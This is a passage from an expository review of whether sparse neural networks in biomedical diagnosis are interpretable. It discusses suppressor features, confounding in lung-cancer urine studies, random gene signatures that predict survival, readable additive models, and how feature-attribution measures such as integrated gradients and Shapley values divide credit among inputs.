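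Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) try to solve this in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the network by a weighted sum that holds only near one patient, then calculates how each feature varies with that sum among similar patients. They illustrate it with an XOR-like problem that includes a suppressor:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

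The class depends on whether the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, and $d$ is noise. The best classifier calculates $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$. For a patient with $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, the local weights of the three features are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor $x_3$ seems as important as $x_1$. But the covariance of $x_3$ with the weighted sum is $(1-2+1)$ times the variance of $d$, which is zero.

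This cancellation works only if the noise links the three features among similar patients as it does in the whole sample. That link disappears in a very small neighbourhood, so the correction does nothing there, while in a large one a weighted sum may approximate the network poorly. The method also needs many similar patients. Gjølbye and colleagues tested it on 40,000 artificial images, where it outperformed the other methods, but they acknowledge that the calculation can become unstable when data are sparse or have many features. Both conditions apply to a study of 88 tumours with 7,022 signals.

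A researcher who only wants to know whether a selected feature is associated with the disease can directly compare its levels in ill and healthy people, preferably in held-out patients. If the levels do not differ, the feature is either a suppressor or matters only in combination with others, and this comparison does not show which.

### Smokers and hospital patients

A real association can also mislead. The lung-cancer samples come from *Noninvasive urinary metabolomic profiling identifies diagnostic and prognostic markers in lung cancer*, by Mathé, Patterson and colleagues, who recruited patients at seven Baltimore-area hospitals and found controls through the Department of Motor Vehicles. A patent based on the same samples, *Method for the diagnosis and prognosis of cancer*, shows how the two groups differed.

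| | Patients (469) | Controls (536) |
|---|---|---|
| Current smokers | 222 (47%) | 71 (13%) |
| Former smokers | 214 (46%) | 249 (46%) |
| Never smoked | 33 (7%) | 216 (40%) |
| African American | 127 (27%) | 239 (45%) |

Predicting cancer for every current smoker and no one else, without using the urine data, would be right for 687 of the 1,005 people, or 68%. Chardin and colleagues' network was right for 81%, so smoking status could account for a good part of its performance, but not all of it. According to the patent, a random forest also identified smoking status from the urine with 87% accuracy, and its three most important signals were breakdown products of nicotine.

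Smoking causes lung cancer, so a network that detects nicotine helps predict the disease. But detecting nicotine reveals nothing about the tumour, and it would add little to the prediction in a screening programme that admits only heavy smokers.

None of the three nicotine products matches the mass of any of the sparse network's top five features. Chardin and colleagues don't identify the third of these features, which has a mass of 126.90. Iodide has that mass, and the contrast agents that hospitals use for CT scans contain iodine. The network may therefore have learned to recognise people who had recently had a scan. This is a guess from the mass alone, and a chemist would have to check it, but the way patients reach a study can leave traces in their urine.

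When the original researchers tested individual markers, they adjusted for smoking, including how much each person had smoked over a lifetime, and for race, sex, year of interview, and time of urine collection. Creatine riboside and N-acetylneuraminic acid, the sparse network's top two features, remained associated with lung cancer. Chardin and colleagues describe no such adjustment for the network as a whole, but they warn that no statistical method can replace a researcher's critical reasoning about confounders.

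Dalal and colleagues later measured the two markers in nonsmokers from two groups, one from Baltimore and one from elsewhere. Together, the markers gave an AUC of 0.94 in the Baltimore group and 0.80 in the other, so smoking is not the whole explanation. The 0.94 may be too high, because only 4 of the 114 patients in Baltimore were African American, compared with 97 of the 203 controls. Dalal and colleagues adjusted their model for race. If that means race was one of the model's inputs, it could have contributed to the 0.94, since race alone would give an AUC of about 0.72.

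*Urinary Metabolite Risk Biomarkers of Lung Cancer* (2016) reports a stricter test, using urine collected from 178 people before their cancer was diagnosed, so a hospital stay or a scan after diagnosis can't explain differences in these samples. Of the four markers in the patent, only creatine riboside was confirmed in the whole group. People with high levels had twice the odds of lung cancer after adjustment for smoking and other factors (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). N-acetylneuraminic acid was associated with cancer only among European Americans.

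The association between creatine riboside and lung cancer is well supported because it held after adjustment, in new participants and in earlier samples. A sparse network also selected the molecule, but that adds little evidence, especially since the network used the same samples as the original study.

### Drivers, drugs and sample tubes

Confounding is harder to rule out in Peyratout and colleagues' study of suspected drug-drivers. If older drivers tended to take different drugs from younger ones, the network could estimate a person's age partly from the drugs. Peyratout and colleagues warn that drug intake may have influenced which features the network selected, and that these features may be relevant only in this dataset.

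The laboratory also measured the samples in 394 batches and changed the type of sample tube during the study. If drivers were older on average in some batches, any signal that varied between batches would be associated with age. If the average age was the same in every batch, such signals would be unrelated to age, but the network might still select one as a suppressor to cancel the batch's effect on other signals. In both cases, a biologist who followed up the signal would be studying how the laboratory handled the samples rather than ageing.

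### Random genes that predict survival

Researchers often support a list of selected genes by showing that it predicts how long patients survive. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this kind of evidence in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They used three signatures (sets of genes whose combined activity serves as a marker) that had no apparent connection to cancer. The signatures came from studies of laughter after a meal, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 women with breast cancer.

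Venet and colleagues then generated random sets of genes to match the sizes of 1,890 signatures from a public database. At the usual 5% significance level, 77% of the random sets were associated with survival, compared with 67% of the database signatures. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, the share was over 90%. They also compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same size. About 40% of the published signatures were more strongly associated with survival than at least 95% of their random sets, and 11 of the 47 did worse than the typical random set.

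The main reason is cell division, which changes the activity of thousands of genes. Fast-dividing tumours tend to be more dangerous. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes that are active together in healthy tissue, and found that 58% of the genes they measured were correlated with it in the tumours. At that rate, the chance that ten randomly chosen genes include none of the correlated ones is about 1 in 6,000. When they adjusted the data for the index, most of the signatures' association with survival disappeared. Removing known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough, because so many other genes are also correlated with the index.

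These associations are real, and a doctor could use them to predict survival, but they do not support a claim about a particular mechanism. If a network selects genes linked to stem cells, those genes may predict survival only because their expression varies with the rate of cell division. The result also helps explain why Ein-Dor and colleagues could find so many different gene lists that predicted breast-cancer survival equally well.

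*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It argues that a signature with a real biological basis should work in several independent groups. This is a fair standard. In the paper's own example, signatures optimised on one group seemed to indicate a more than 20-fold higher risk there but were useless in others. However, Venet and colleagues repeated their broader comparison in a second group of patients, where 52% of the database signatures were still associated with survival. A random set of genes can work in many groups if cell division affects survival in all of them.

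A better test is to compare a signature with random sets of the same size. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* made this kind of comparison and found that published signatures did better than random ones. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* compared its signature with 1,000 random sets, and the signature beat most of them in breast cancer (p = 0.038), colon cancer (p = 0.035) and lung cancer (p = 0.001). Studies of sparse networks could run the same simple check by drawing random lists from the features that the network could have selected.

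### Explanations for the wrong genes

Another common argument, that the selected features make biological sense, can be weak, as an episode at Duke University shows. Researchers there published lists of genes, based on experiments with cancer cells, that were supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes tried to reproduce the results and described what they found in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009).

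One list contained 45 genes for predicting the response to cisplatin, a drug that damages the DNA of cancer cells. Baggerly and Coombes could reproduce 41 of them only by shifting the names by one row, because the published list named a neighbouring gene in the table instead of the one the software had chosen. The software had not selected the other four, and the chip used in the experiment could not measure two of them. These four included the DNA-repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4, which the original paper had singled out for the sensible reason that cells that repair their DNA well can resist cisplatin.

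Baggerly and Coombes also found that the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" had been swapped in some of the data. Biological reasoning about a gene list could not reveal this error, because the same genes best separate the two groups whichever one is called sensitive. But the swap would reverse the predictions, and doctors could give patients the drug least likely to help. Duke was already running clinical trials that used such predictions to choose treatments. It ended the trials in 2010, and journals retracted several of the papers.

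A plausible biological explanation for a list of selected features is evidence that the list is correct only to the extent that wrong lists are harder to explain. If a biologist can find a good explanation for 90% of correct lists and 70% of wrong ones, finding one raises the chance that a list is correct from, say, 50% to only 56%. Explanations are easy to find for cancer data because so many genes and molecules have some published link to cancer.

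Chardin and colleagues connect two molecules on the breast-tumour list to the breakdown of glutamine, which they describe as a key feature of metabolic changes in cancer cells. But all 271 samples in that dataset are tumours, so a general feature of cancer does not explain the difference between the types the network had to tell apart.

The brain-tumour result is much better evidence, because biologists knew beforehand that 2-hydroxyglutarate should stand out, and a faulty analysis would almost never rank five of that molecule's signals at the top. This is a fair *positive control*, a test on a case where researchers know the answer, and it shows that the network can find a strong marker. An unfamiliar molecule on another list could still be a false discovery, particularly if its signal is much weaker.

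### From a marker to a part in the disease

According to the patent, creatine riboside and N-acetylneuraminic acid were more abundant in 48 early lung tumours than in the healthy tissue next to them. Both samples came from the same patient, so differences between patients, such as smoking history and race, cannot explain the result. The higher levels suggest that the tumour produces or accumulates the molecules, but it may not need them to grow. To find out, researchers would have to change the level of a molecule in tumour cells and observe the effect.

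Some studies of sparse networks use data from interventions, such as the single-cell experiments in which researchers switched off genes. If the treated and untreated cells were otherwise alike, the intervention caused the differences between them. The selected genes can then show what the switched-off gene does in those cells, but not whether it matters to patients.

Mellinghoff and colleagues (2023) tested vorasidenib, a drug that blocks the mutated IDH enzyme, in a randomised trial of 331 people with slow-growing brain tumours. The median time before the disease progressed was 27.7 months with the drug and 11.1 months with a placebo. This is strong evidence that the enzyme plays a part in the disease. It also supports a role for 2-hydroxyglutarate, although blocking the enzyme could have other effects. A classifier trained on stored tumour samples could not have provided this evidence,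 however few features it used.

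## Whether a network with few inputs has a rule that can be followed

The fourth premise of the argument from few inputs is that a person can follow the network's decision. To do so, the person must know the rule the network applies as well as the names of its inputs. A doctor may know that a network uses five molecules, all of them genuine markers of a disease, without knowing what the network does with them.

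### Five names and 770 numbers

Suppose a projection leaves five features in a network with two outputs and 96 hidden units, the number of units in Chardin and colleagues' first layer. The network then has 770 adjustable numbers. These are 5 × 96 = 480 weights from the features to the hidden units, 96 × 2 = 192 weights from the hidden units to the outputs, and one constant for each of the 96 hidden units and two outputs. A linear score with the same five features has six adjustable numbers, five weights and a constant.

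The network's numbers are also harder to read. In a linear score, an extra unit of a marker always changes the result by the same amount. In the network, each hidden unit outputs zero for some patients and not for others. Among patients for whom the same units are active, the network is an ordinary linear score, but each set of active units gives a different one. In the space of five measurements, 96 units can create up to

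$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{96}{i}\approx 65\text{ million}$$

regions, each with its own score. A trained network may create far fewer, but with 88 training patients, at most 88 regions contain anyone from the training data.

Even a very small network can make its inputs hard to interpret. Suppose markers A and B are each either high (1) or low (0), all four combinations are equally common, and a patient is ill if exactly one marker is high. This is the XOR pattern that defeated most of the selection methods in Passemiers and colleagues' benchmark. Neither marker means anything alone, since half the patients are ill whether it is high or low. A network with two hidden units classifies everyone correctly:

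$$\text{score}=\max(0,\,A-B)+\max(0,\,B-A).$$

The weights leaving A are 1 and −1. Someone who knows which two inputs the network uses, and even these weights, can't tell whether a high A is a bad sign without knowing the value of B. The rule is short enough to write on a card, but a network trained on real data might spread it over 96 units and mix it with noise.

Genes can depend on one another in a similar way. *Interpretable generative deep learning* describes a hypothetical circuit of three genes in which two need the third to function, for example because it makes a molecule they require. The levels of the first two are then of little use for judging the circuit's activity unless the level of the third is also known.

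### What a short list makes possible

A network with five inputs is still much easier to examine than one with thousands. A researcher could set each feature to low, medium or high and print the prediction for all 243 combinations. With ten features there would be 59,049.

Researchers can also plot the prediction against one or two features at a time. Five features form 10 pairs. The 40 or so signals that one projection kept in the lung data form 780 pairs, and the 2,694 in the smaller age network form about 3.6 million. Each plot depends on the values chosen for the other features. In the XOR example, the prediction rises with A if B is low, falls with A if B is high, and does not change with A if the plot averages over B. A plot of A and B together shows the whole rule, but two-feature plots could miss a pattern that involves three features.

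A short list of molecules can also lead to a cheaper test, once researchers have retrained the model on measurements of those molecules alone. *Enforcing Feature Sparseness while Preserving Reliable Classification for Prototype-Based Models* (Kaden, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) mentions the cost of follow-up analyses as a reason for sparsity and measures how sparsity affects performance. The classifier assigns each patient to the class of the most similar typical example. Its performance is measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. On 569 breast tumours, the score was 0.962 with all 30 features, 0.936 with an average of 15, and 0.815 with an average of 3.5. The classifier was noticeably less accurate when the list was short enough to read at a glance, although these data have many more patients than features, so overfitting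 was less of a problem to begin with.

A reader can also spot an absurd input in a short list. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the equipment, not the patient. If "type of X-ray machine" were one of five listed inputs, a radiologist would probably object. A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If they enter 130 items by hand and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain a mistake, compared with 5% for forms with five items.

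All these benefits shrink as the list of inputs grows. Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two. An odd entry is easy to miss among 120 mass-spectrometry codes, and a network that uses thousands of signals still requires the original equipment. Kaden and colleagues consider interpretation impractical when a model uses hundreds or thousands of genes.

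### Models with a readable rule

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, instead of black boxes with separate explanations. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. Rudin also points out that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not reveal what the network does with it. Similarly, a list of the molecules a network uses does not reveal what it does with them.

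The simplest readable model is a linear score with a few whole-number weights. Rudin gives an example with five items that estimates the risk of another arrest within three years. Four items add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The printed risks follow the formula

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-\text{score}}},$$

so one point means a 50% risk and two points mean 73.1%. Doctors already use hundreds of scores of this type. They can also combine such a score with information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor who knows that a recent infection has raised one of the blood values can discount its points.

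A linear score can't represent a risk that is high at both ends of a range, as it may be for body weight. An *additive model* can, because it gives each feature its own curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of disease. Ledent and Liu's sparse network has this form. So does the *explainable boosting machine*, which *InterpretML* (2019) describes. It builds the curves from many small decision trees, working on one feature at a time in rotation and changing each curve only slightly at each step. To follow a prediction, a doctor finds the patient's value on each curve and adds up the heights. If the curve for asthma wrongly lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia, as in Lipton's example, a doctor could see this and a programmer could flatten that one curve.

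No sum of one-feature curves can represent XOR, where a patient is ill if exactly one of A and B is present. Let $f$ and $g$ be the curves for A and B, with the constant included in them. Classifying the two ill combinations correctly requires $f(1)+g(0)>0$ and $f(0)+g(1)>0$, so the four terms must add up to more than zero. Classifying the two healthy combinations correctly requires the same four terms to add up to less than zero. Additive models can represent XOR if they include terms for pairs of features. Researchers can draw each of these terms as a map, which has only four cells for A and B.

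Additive models can become unreadable too. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, warn that these machines are harder to interpret with many features, and use the Lasso to drop the less relevant terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the curves and maps in additive models are often too irregular to check against medical knowledge, and instead restricts each map to a single smooth hill or valley. A readable rule can still be wrong about the disease. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a model built from readable rules, but cautions that these rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts and should not serve as diagnostic thresholds without expert validation.

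### Do networks need their complexity?

The main argument for networks is that they can find interactions nobody thought to specify. *Artificial neural networks modeling gene-environment interaction* tested this in 16 simulated situations, and the networks captured the pattern of risk in all of them. Plain logistic regression, which converts a linear score to a probability, failed completely in some. It did much better on average when the researchers added separate terms for the genotypes, and in one type of situation it then fitted better than the networks. Logistic regression, the readable model, could therefore often compete with the networks, but only after someone had given it suitable terms.

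*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) acknowledges that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, but finds them competitive with networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. The loss in performance can be noticeable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model.

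Rudin denies only that such gaps are inevitable. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why they may be rare in noisy data. When outcomes are partly random, complex models overfit, so researchers have to use simpler ones. Many different models then predict about equally well, and some are likely to be readable. The Rashomon set that makes lists of features unstable may also contain a model that a doctor can follow.

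This argument assumes that simple models can approximate the complex ones, which noise does not guarantee. Suppose 20% of the diagnoses in the XOR example are wrong at random. The true rule is then 80% accurate, but the best linear score matches that rule on only three of the four combinations and is 65% accurate. The argument is therefore convincing only where strong interactions are uncommon or a readable model includes the interactions that matter.

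Heil, Crawford and Greene (2023), in *The effect of non-linear signal in classification problems using gene expression*, tested whether gene expression data contain patterns that a linear model can't use. They compared logistic regression with two neural networks on the 5,000 most variable genes, in datasets of about 17,000 to 24,000 samples. Logistic regression was slightly better at predicting tissue, and the networks were slightly better at predicting sex. When they removed the linear signal from the data, logistic regression did no better than guessing, but the networks still made useful predictions.

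The genes therefore contained non-linear patterns, but these held mostly the same information as the linear ones, so the networks gained little or no advantage from using them. Tissue and sex are easier to recognise than most disease outcomes, and a disease might depend more on interactions between genes. Although the logistic regression was linear, it used all 5,000 genes, so its formula was long.

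### Comparisons on gene and clinical data

On the brain, lung and thyroid data described earlier, a linear method came within about two points of the sparse network's accuracy. The gap on the lung data was smaller than the variation between runs.

A linear model can also use very few genes. Mathur, Liquet and colleagues (2026), in *Parsimonious Subset Selection for Generalized Linear Models with Biomedical Applications*, look for the set of $k$ features that gives the best fit. A computer can't try every set, since there are more than $10^{31}$ ways to choose 12 genes from 2,308. Their method instead gives each gene a dial $t_j$ between 0 and 1, requires the dials to add up to $k$, and minimises

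$$-\frac1n\,\ell(t_1\beta_1,\dots,t_p\beta_p)+\delta\sum_j(1-t_j^2)\,\beta_j^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $p$ is the number of genes, $\beta_j$ is the weight of gene $j$, and $\ell$ measures how well the weighted genes fit the labels. The second term penalises any gene whose dial is below 1. The algorithm gradually raises $\delta$, which pushes the dials towards 0 or 1, and then refits the model with the $k$ chosen genes. It is much faster than trying every set of $k$ genes, but may miss the best one.

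Mathur and colleagues applied the method to four types of childhood tumour, with 63 samples for training and 20 for testing.

| Method | Genes | Correct, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best subset | 8 | 19 |
| Best subset | 12 | 20 |
| Group lasso, size chosen by cross-validation | 28 or 30 | 19 |
| Group lasso, size chosen on the test samples | 35 | 20 |

According to Mathur and colleagues, a neural network from 2001 also classified every sample correctly, but it used 96 genes. The 12-gene model computes three scores, each with 12 weights and a constant, so it has only 39 parameters. A network with the same 12 genes as inputs, 96 hidden units and four outputs would have 1,636.

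The result shows that this task doesn't require a network, but it doesn't establish that 12 genes are enough. Mathur and colleagues tried every number of genes up to 50 and picked 12 as the smallest with a perfect score on the test samples, so those samples helped choose the model. Even without this problem, classifying all 20 test tumours correctly would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%.

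*Escaping the forest* (Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent defence of sparse networks. Its network, sTabNet, groups related genes and connects each hidden unit only to the genes in one group, which makes the weights sparse without removing any genes. An extra layer ranks the genes by learning an attention weight for each one. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed the top-ranked features. This shows that those features matter, but not how the network combines them.

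sTabNet had a median accuracy of 0.71 on ten general benchmark tables, compared with 0.70 for models built from decision trees. On breast-cancer data, the difference between sTabNet and the tree method XGBoost was statistically significant (p = 0.035), although Raieli and colleagues describe the results as comparable. An ordinary network mostly predicted the largest class, so sparse connections seem to be a real improvement on dense ones.

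The main classification comparisons are with trees and other networks, so they don't show whether logistic regression would have done as well. Heil and colleagues consider a linear baseline critical. Rudin proposed that organisations introducing black-box models should have to report the accuracy of interpretable models for the same task.

When a clinical table has a moderate number of meaningful features, additive models may gain little over linear ones. Koike compared methods on 21 health indicators from 70,692 people, with and without diabetes. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825, a boosting machine with one curve per feature 0.829, and one that also included pairs of features 0.831. Adding pairs therefore gained 0.002, which is within the spread across folds of 0.002 to 0.003. On bicycle hire data, however, adding pairs halved the boosting machine's error, so researchers have to check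 whether interactions matter in their own data.

### Readable curves with unreadable inputs

Readable models are harder to build for brain scans, because a single point in an image means little by itself. In *An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to turn scans into features and a boosting machine to combine them. The AUC for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people was 0.969, which they describe as comparable to leading black-box models. In a separate group of patients, the AUC was 0.871 for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from people who had noticed memory problems themselves.

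*GL-ICNN* (Kang, Jiskoot and colleagues, 2025), a related model from the same research group, trains the networks and the boosting machine together and reached an AUC of 0.956. Replacing the network features with measured brain volumes lowered the AUC to 0.904 (p = 0.04), while replacing the boosting machine with a linear score on the same network features lowered it to 0.883 (p = 0.01). The test set contained only about 86 people, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. For predicting which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years, the AUC was 0.694, and none of the differences was significant.

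The boosting machine shows how much each brain region contributes, and the most influential regions included the hippocampus, which doctors already link to the disease. But each input is the output of another network, so a curve may show that the risk rises with the hippocampus feature without showing whether that feature measures shrinkage, texture or something about the scanner. Using brain volumes as inputs avoids this problem but makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

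Better measurements may reduce that loss. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a boosting machine that used cognitive test scores and brain scan markers from 1,042 people with mild cognitive impairment. It predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within five years with an AUC of 0.92. Kang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.750 for a similar task in 2026, but the inputs differed and the prediction periods may have too, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

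## What per-feature influence measures compute

A researcher who keeps a neural network instead of a readable model can still score the influence of each input. Gille and colleagues ranked their thyroid features with DeepLIFT, one of several common influence measures. These measures compute different quantities, so two of them can rank different features highest for the same patient even when both are calculated correctly.

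### Four measures

*Gradient saliency* is the simplest. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for one class and $x$ is the list of a patient's measurements, the saliency of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient for feature $i$ measures how fast the class score would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same. It can miss an obvious influence. Suppose a risk score depends on a single marker, rises from 0 to 1 as the marker goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for higher levels. For a patient with a marker level of 2, the gradient is zero, although the marker is the only reason the risk score is high.

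*Integrated gradients* compare the patient with a *reference*, a second set of measurements $x'$. The computer moves all the features from the reference values to the patient's values along a straight line and averages the gradient on the way:

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With a reference level of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the marker a score of 1. The integrated gradients scores of all the features add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the patient's output and the reference output. This property is called *completeness*.

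*DeepLIFT* divides up the same difference but looks only at the two end points. In a network with one hidden layer, its usual rule gives feature $i$ the score

$$(x_i-x_i')\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{h_j-h_j'}{z_j-z_j'}\,v_j ,$$

where $z_j$ is the total that reaches hidden unit $j$, $h_j$ is the unit's output after negative totals become zero, $v_j$ is the weight from the unit to the class score, and a prime marks the value for the reference. Each unit's change is shared among the features according to how far each one moved the unit's total. With one hidden layer the result is identical to integrated gradients, because each total changes at a constant rate along the straight line. The thyroid network has one hidden layer before its two class scores, so for those scores it makes no difference which of the two measures a researcher uses. In deeper networks they can differ.

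*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. For $n$ features that together form the set $F$, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the network's output when the features in $S$ take the patient's values and the rest take stand-in values. The fractions turn the sum into an average over every possible order of revealing the features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in the output when the patient's value replaces the stand-in for that feature.

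Even a small formula can get three different answers. Let $f=a^2b$, and take a patient with $a=b=1$. (DeepLIFT is missing from the table because it needs a network's hidden units, not just a formula.)

| Measure | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | How fast does the output change with this input alone? |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | How do the inputs share the difference if all of them move together? |
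| Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How do they share it if they switch one at a time, in random order? |

### Scores for one patient and averages over many

All four measures give separate scores for each patient, but the clinical papers mostly report averages. The thyroid ranking, for example, consists of means over three random seeds and four rounds of cross-validation. In their benchmark, Passemiers and colleagues followed the common practice of averaging the absolute values of the individual scores. Otherwise, positive and negative scores can cancel. In a weighted sum, if a feature's scores are measured relative to the average patient, their mean is exactly zero, however large the feature's weight.

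Taking absolute values solves that problem but discards the direction of the influence. The thyroid ranking shows that the ultrasound grade has the most influence across all nodules, but a doctor cannot tell from it whether the grade made one patient's nodule look more or less suspicious.

An average can also hide a feature that matters a lot to a few people. Suppose one marker scores 1 in five patients out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, while another scores 0.1 in everyone. Their averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so the second marker ranks higher, although the first may have decided the diagnosis for five people. Averaging does reduce noise, as Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. An average is meaningful in their artificial data because the same features matter for every case, which may not be true of a disease with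 several biological subtypes.

### Compared with whom?

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Let $f=ab$, with $a=b=1$ for the patient. The references (0, 0) and (1, 0) both give an output of 0, so the attributions sum to 1 in either case. With (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign 0.5 to each feature. With (1, 0), both assign 0 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, because $a$ already has the patient's value in the reference.

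The small XOR network from the previous section, which calls a patient ill if exactly one of markers A and B is high, has the same problem. If an ill patient has a high A and a low B, the measure attributes the difference in prediction entirely to A when the patient is compared with a healthy person whose markers are both low, and entirely to B when the healthy person's markers are both high. Both comparisons are correct, but a doctor who sees only one gets a one-sided explanation.

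Software for Shapley values often compares a person with a reference group, so a value that is common in the group gets little credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two numbers, each equal to 1 or 2. For a case with two 2s, each number's score is the share of the group that has a 1 in that position. If 90% of the group have a 2 in the first position and 10% have a 2 in the second, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although both numbers add the same amount to the sum. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because the scores are meant to explain why a case differs from the average. But a patient's highest-scoring marker could then change if a hospital replaced a reference group of healthy volunteers with one of other suspected cases.

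Another common reference is a list of zeros, which Passemiers and colleagues used for both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Gille and colleagues scaled each thyroid feature to an average of zero but did not state their reference. If it was zero, their scores compare every nodule with one that is average in all 12 features. No such nodule exists, in the training data or elsewhere, because the patient's sex would have to be between male and female.

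### Signals that rise and fall together

Shapley values also depend on how the software chooses stand-ins for the features that are still hidden. If $X_{\bar S}$ are the hidden features, two common definitions are

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\quad\text{and}\quad v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The *marginal* version (left) draws stand-ins from all patients. The *conditional* version (right) draws them only from patients who share the values revealed so far.

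Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two identical markers. Suppose a network's output equals marker 1, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and marker 2 always equals marker 1. For a patient whose markers are both 1, the output is 0.5 above the average. In the marginal version, marker 1 gets the whole 0.5 and marker 2 gets nothing, because the network's output doesn't depend on it. In the conditional version, revealing either marker also reveals the other, so whichever is revealed first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Each marker is revealed first half the time, so each gets 0.25.

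Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version because it corresponds to setting one input by hand and leaving the others alone, as one would when testing a machine. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object to giving credit to features that a model never uses. They argue that the different versions give such different results that a common justification for Shapley values, the proof that no other method has certain desirable properties, means little in practice.

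The marginal version also has a weakness. It gives the network inputs that describe impossible patients, such as one with a high value for marker 1 and a low value for its copy. The network's output for such inputs can be almost anything, because no training example resembles them. Neither version is best for every purpose, so Chen and colleagues base the choice on the application.

In mass spectrometry, one molecule can produce several signals, so the choice between the marginal and conditional versions can change which molecule has the top signal. Suppose the five signals from 2-hydroxyglutarate in the brain-tumour data were exact copies with a total score of 1, the network used only one of them, and an unrelated molecule had a single signal with a score of 0.3. The marginal version gives the full score of 1 to the copy the network uses, so 2-hydroxyglutarate has the top signal. The conditional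 version gives each copy 0.2, so the other molecule's signal ranks first. The marginal version would also give each copy 0.2 if the network spread its weight evenly over all five.

A molecule's rank can therefore depend on how many charged forms it takes in the spectrometer. Summing the scores of all its signals for each patient before ranking would solve this, but only where a chemist has identified which signals come from the same molecule.

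Retraining can also change the order of features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once agree with each trained model's own scores, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. Their proof, which they also checked by computer, is that if one trained model relies more on feature A and another relies more on feature B, any fixed order of A and B contradicts one model's scores.

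Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. In theory, two retrained models should disagree about the order of two interchangeable features half the time, and Caraker and colleagues measured 48% on a breast-cancer dataset. Their experiments mainly used models built from decision trees. The theorem does not apply if every retrained model ranks the features in the same order.

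They recommend averaging the scores over about 25 retrained models and reporting features with nearly equal scores as tied. For the brain-tumour data, it would make sense to report that several signals of one molecule matter jointly. However, the average describes what this kind of training tends to produce, and the network that classified a particular patient may rely almost entirely on one of the tied signals.

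### High scores for features unrelated to the disease

Suppose an ill patient has a noise level of 3 in the blood test described earlier, where marker 2 contains only the noise in marker 1. The markers read 4 and 3, compared with averages of 0.5 and 0. Relative to the average patient, integrated gradients give marker 1 a score of 3.5 and marker 2 a score of −3. Marker 2 looks like strong evidence against the disease, although the two are unrelated.

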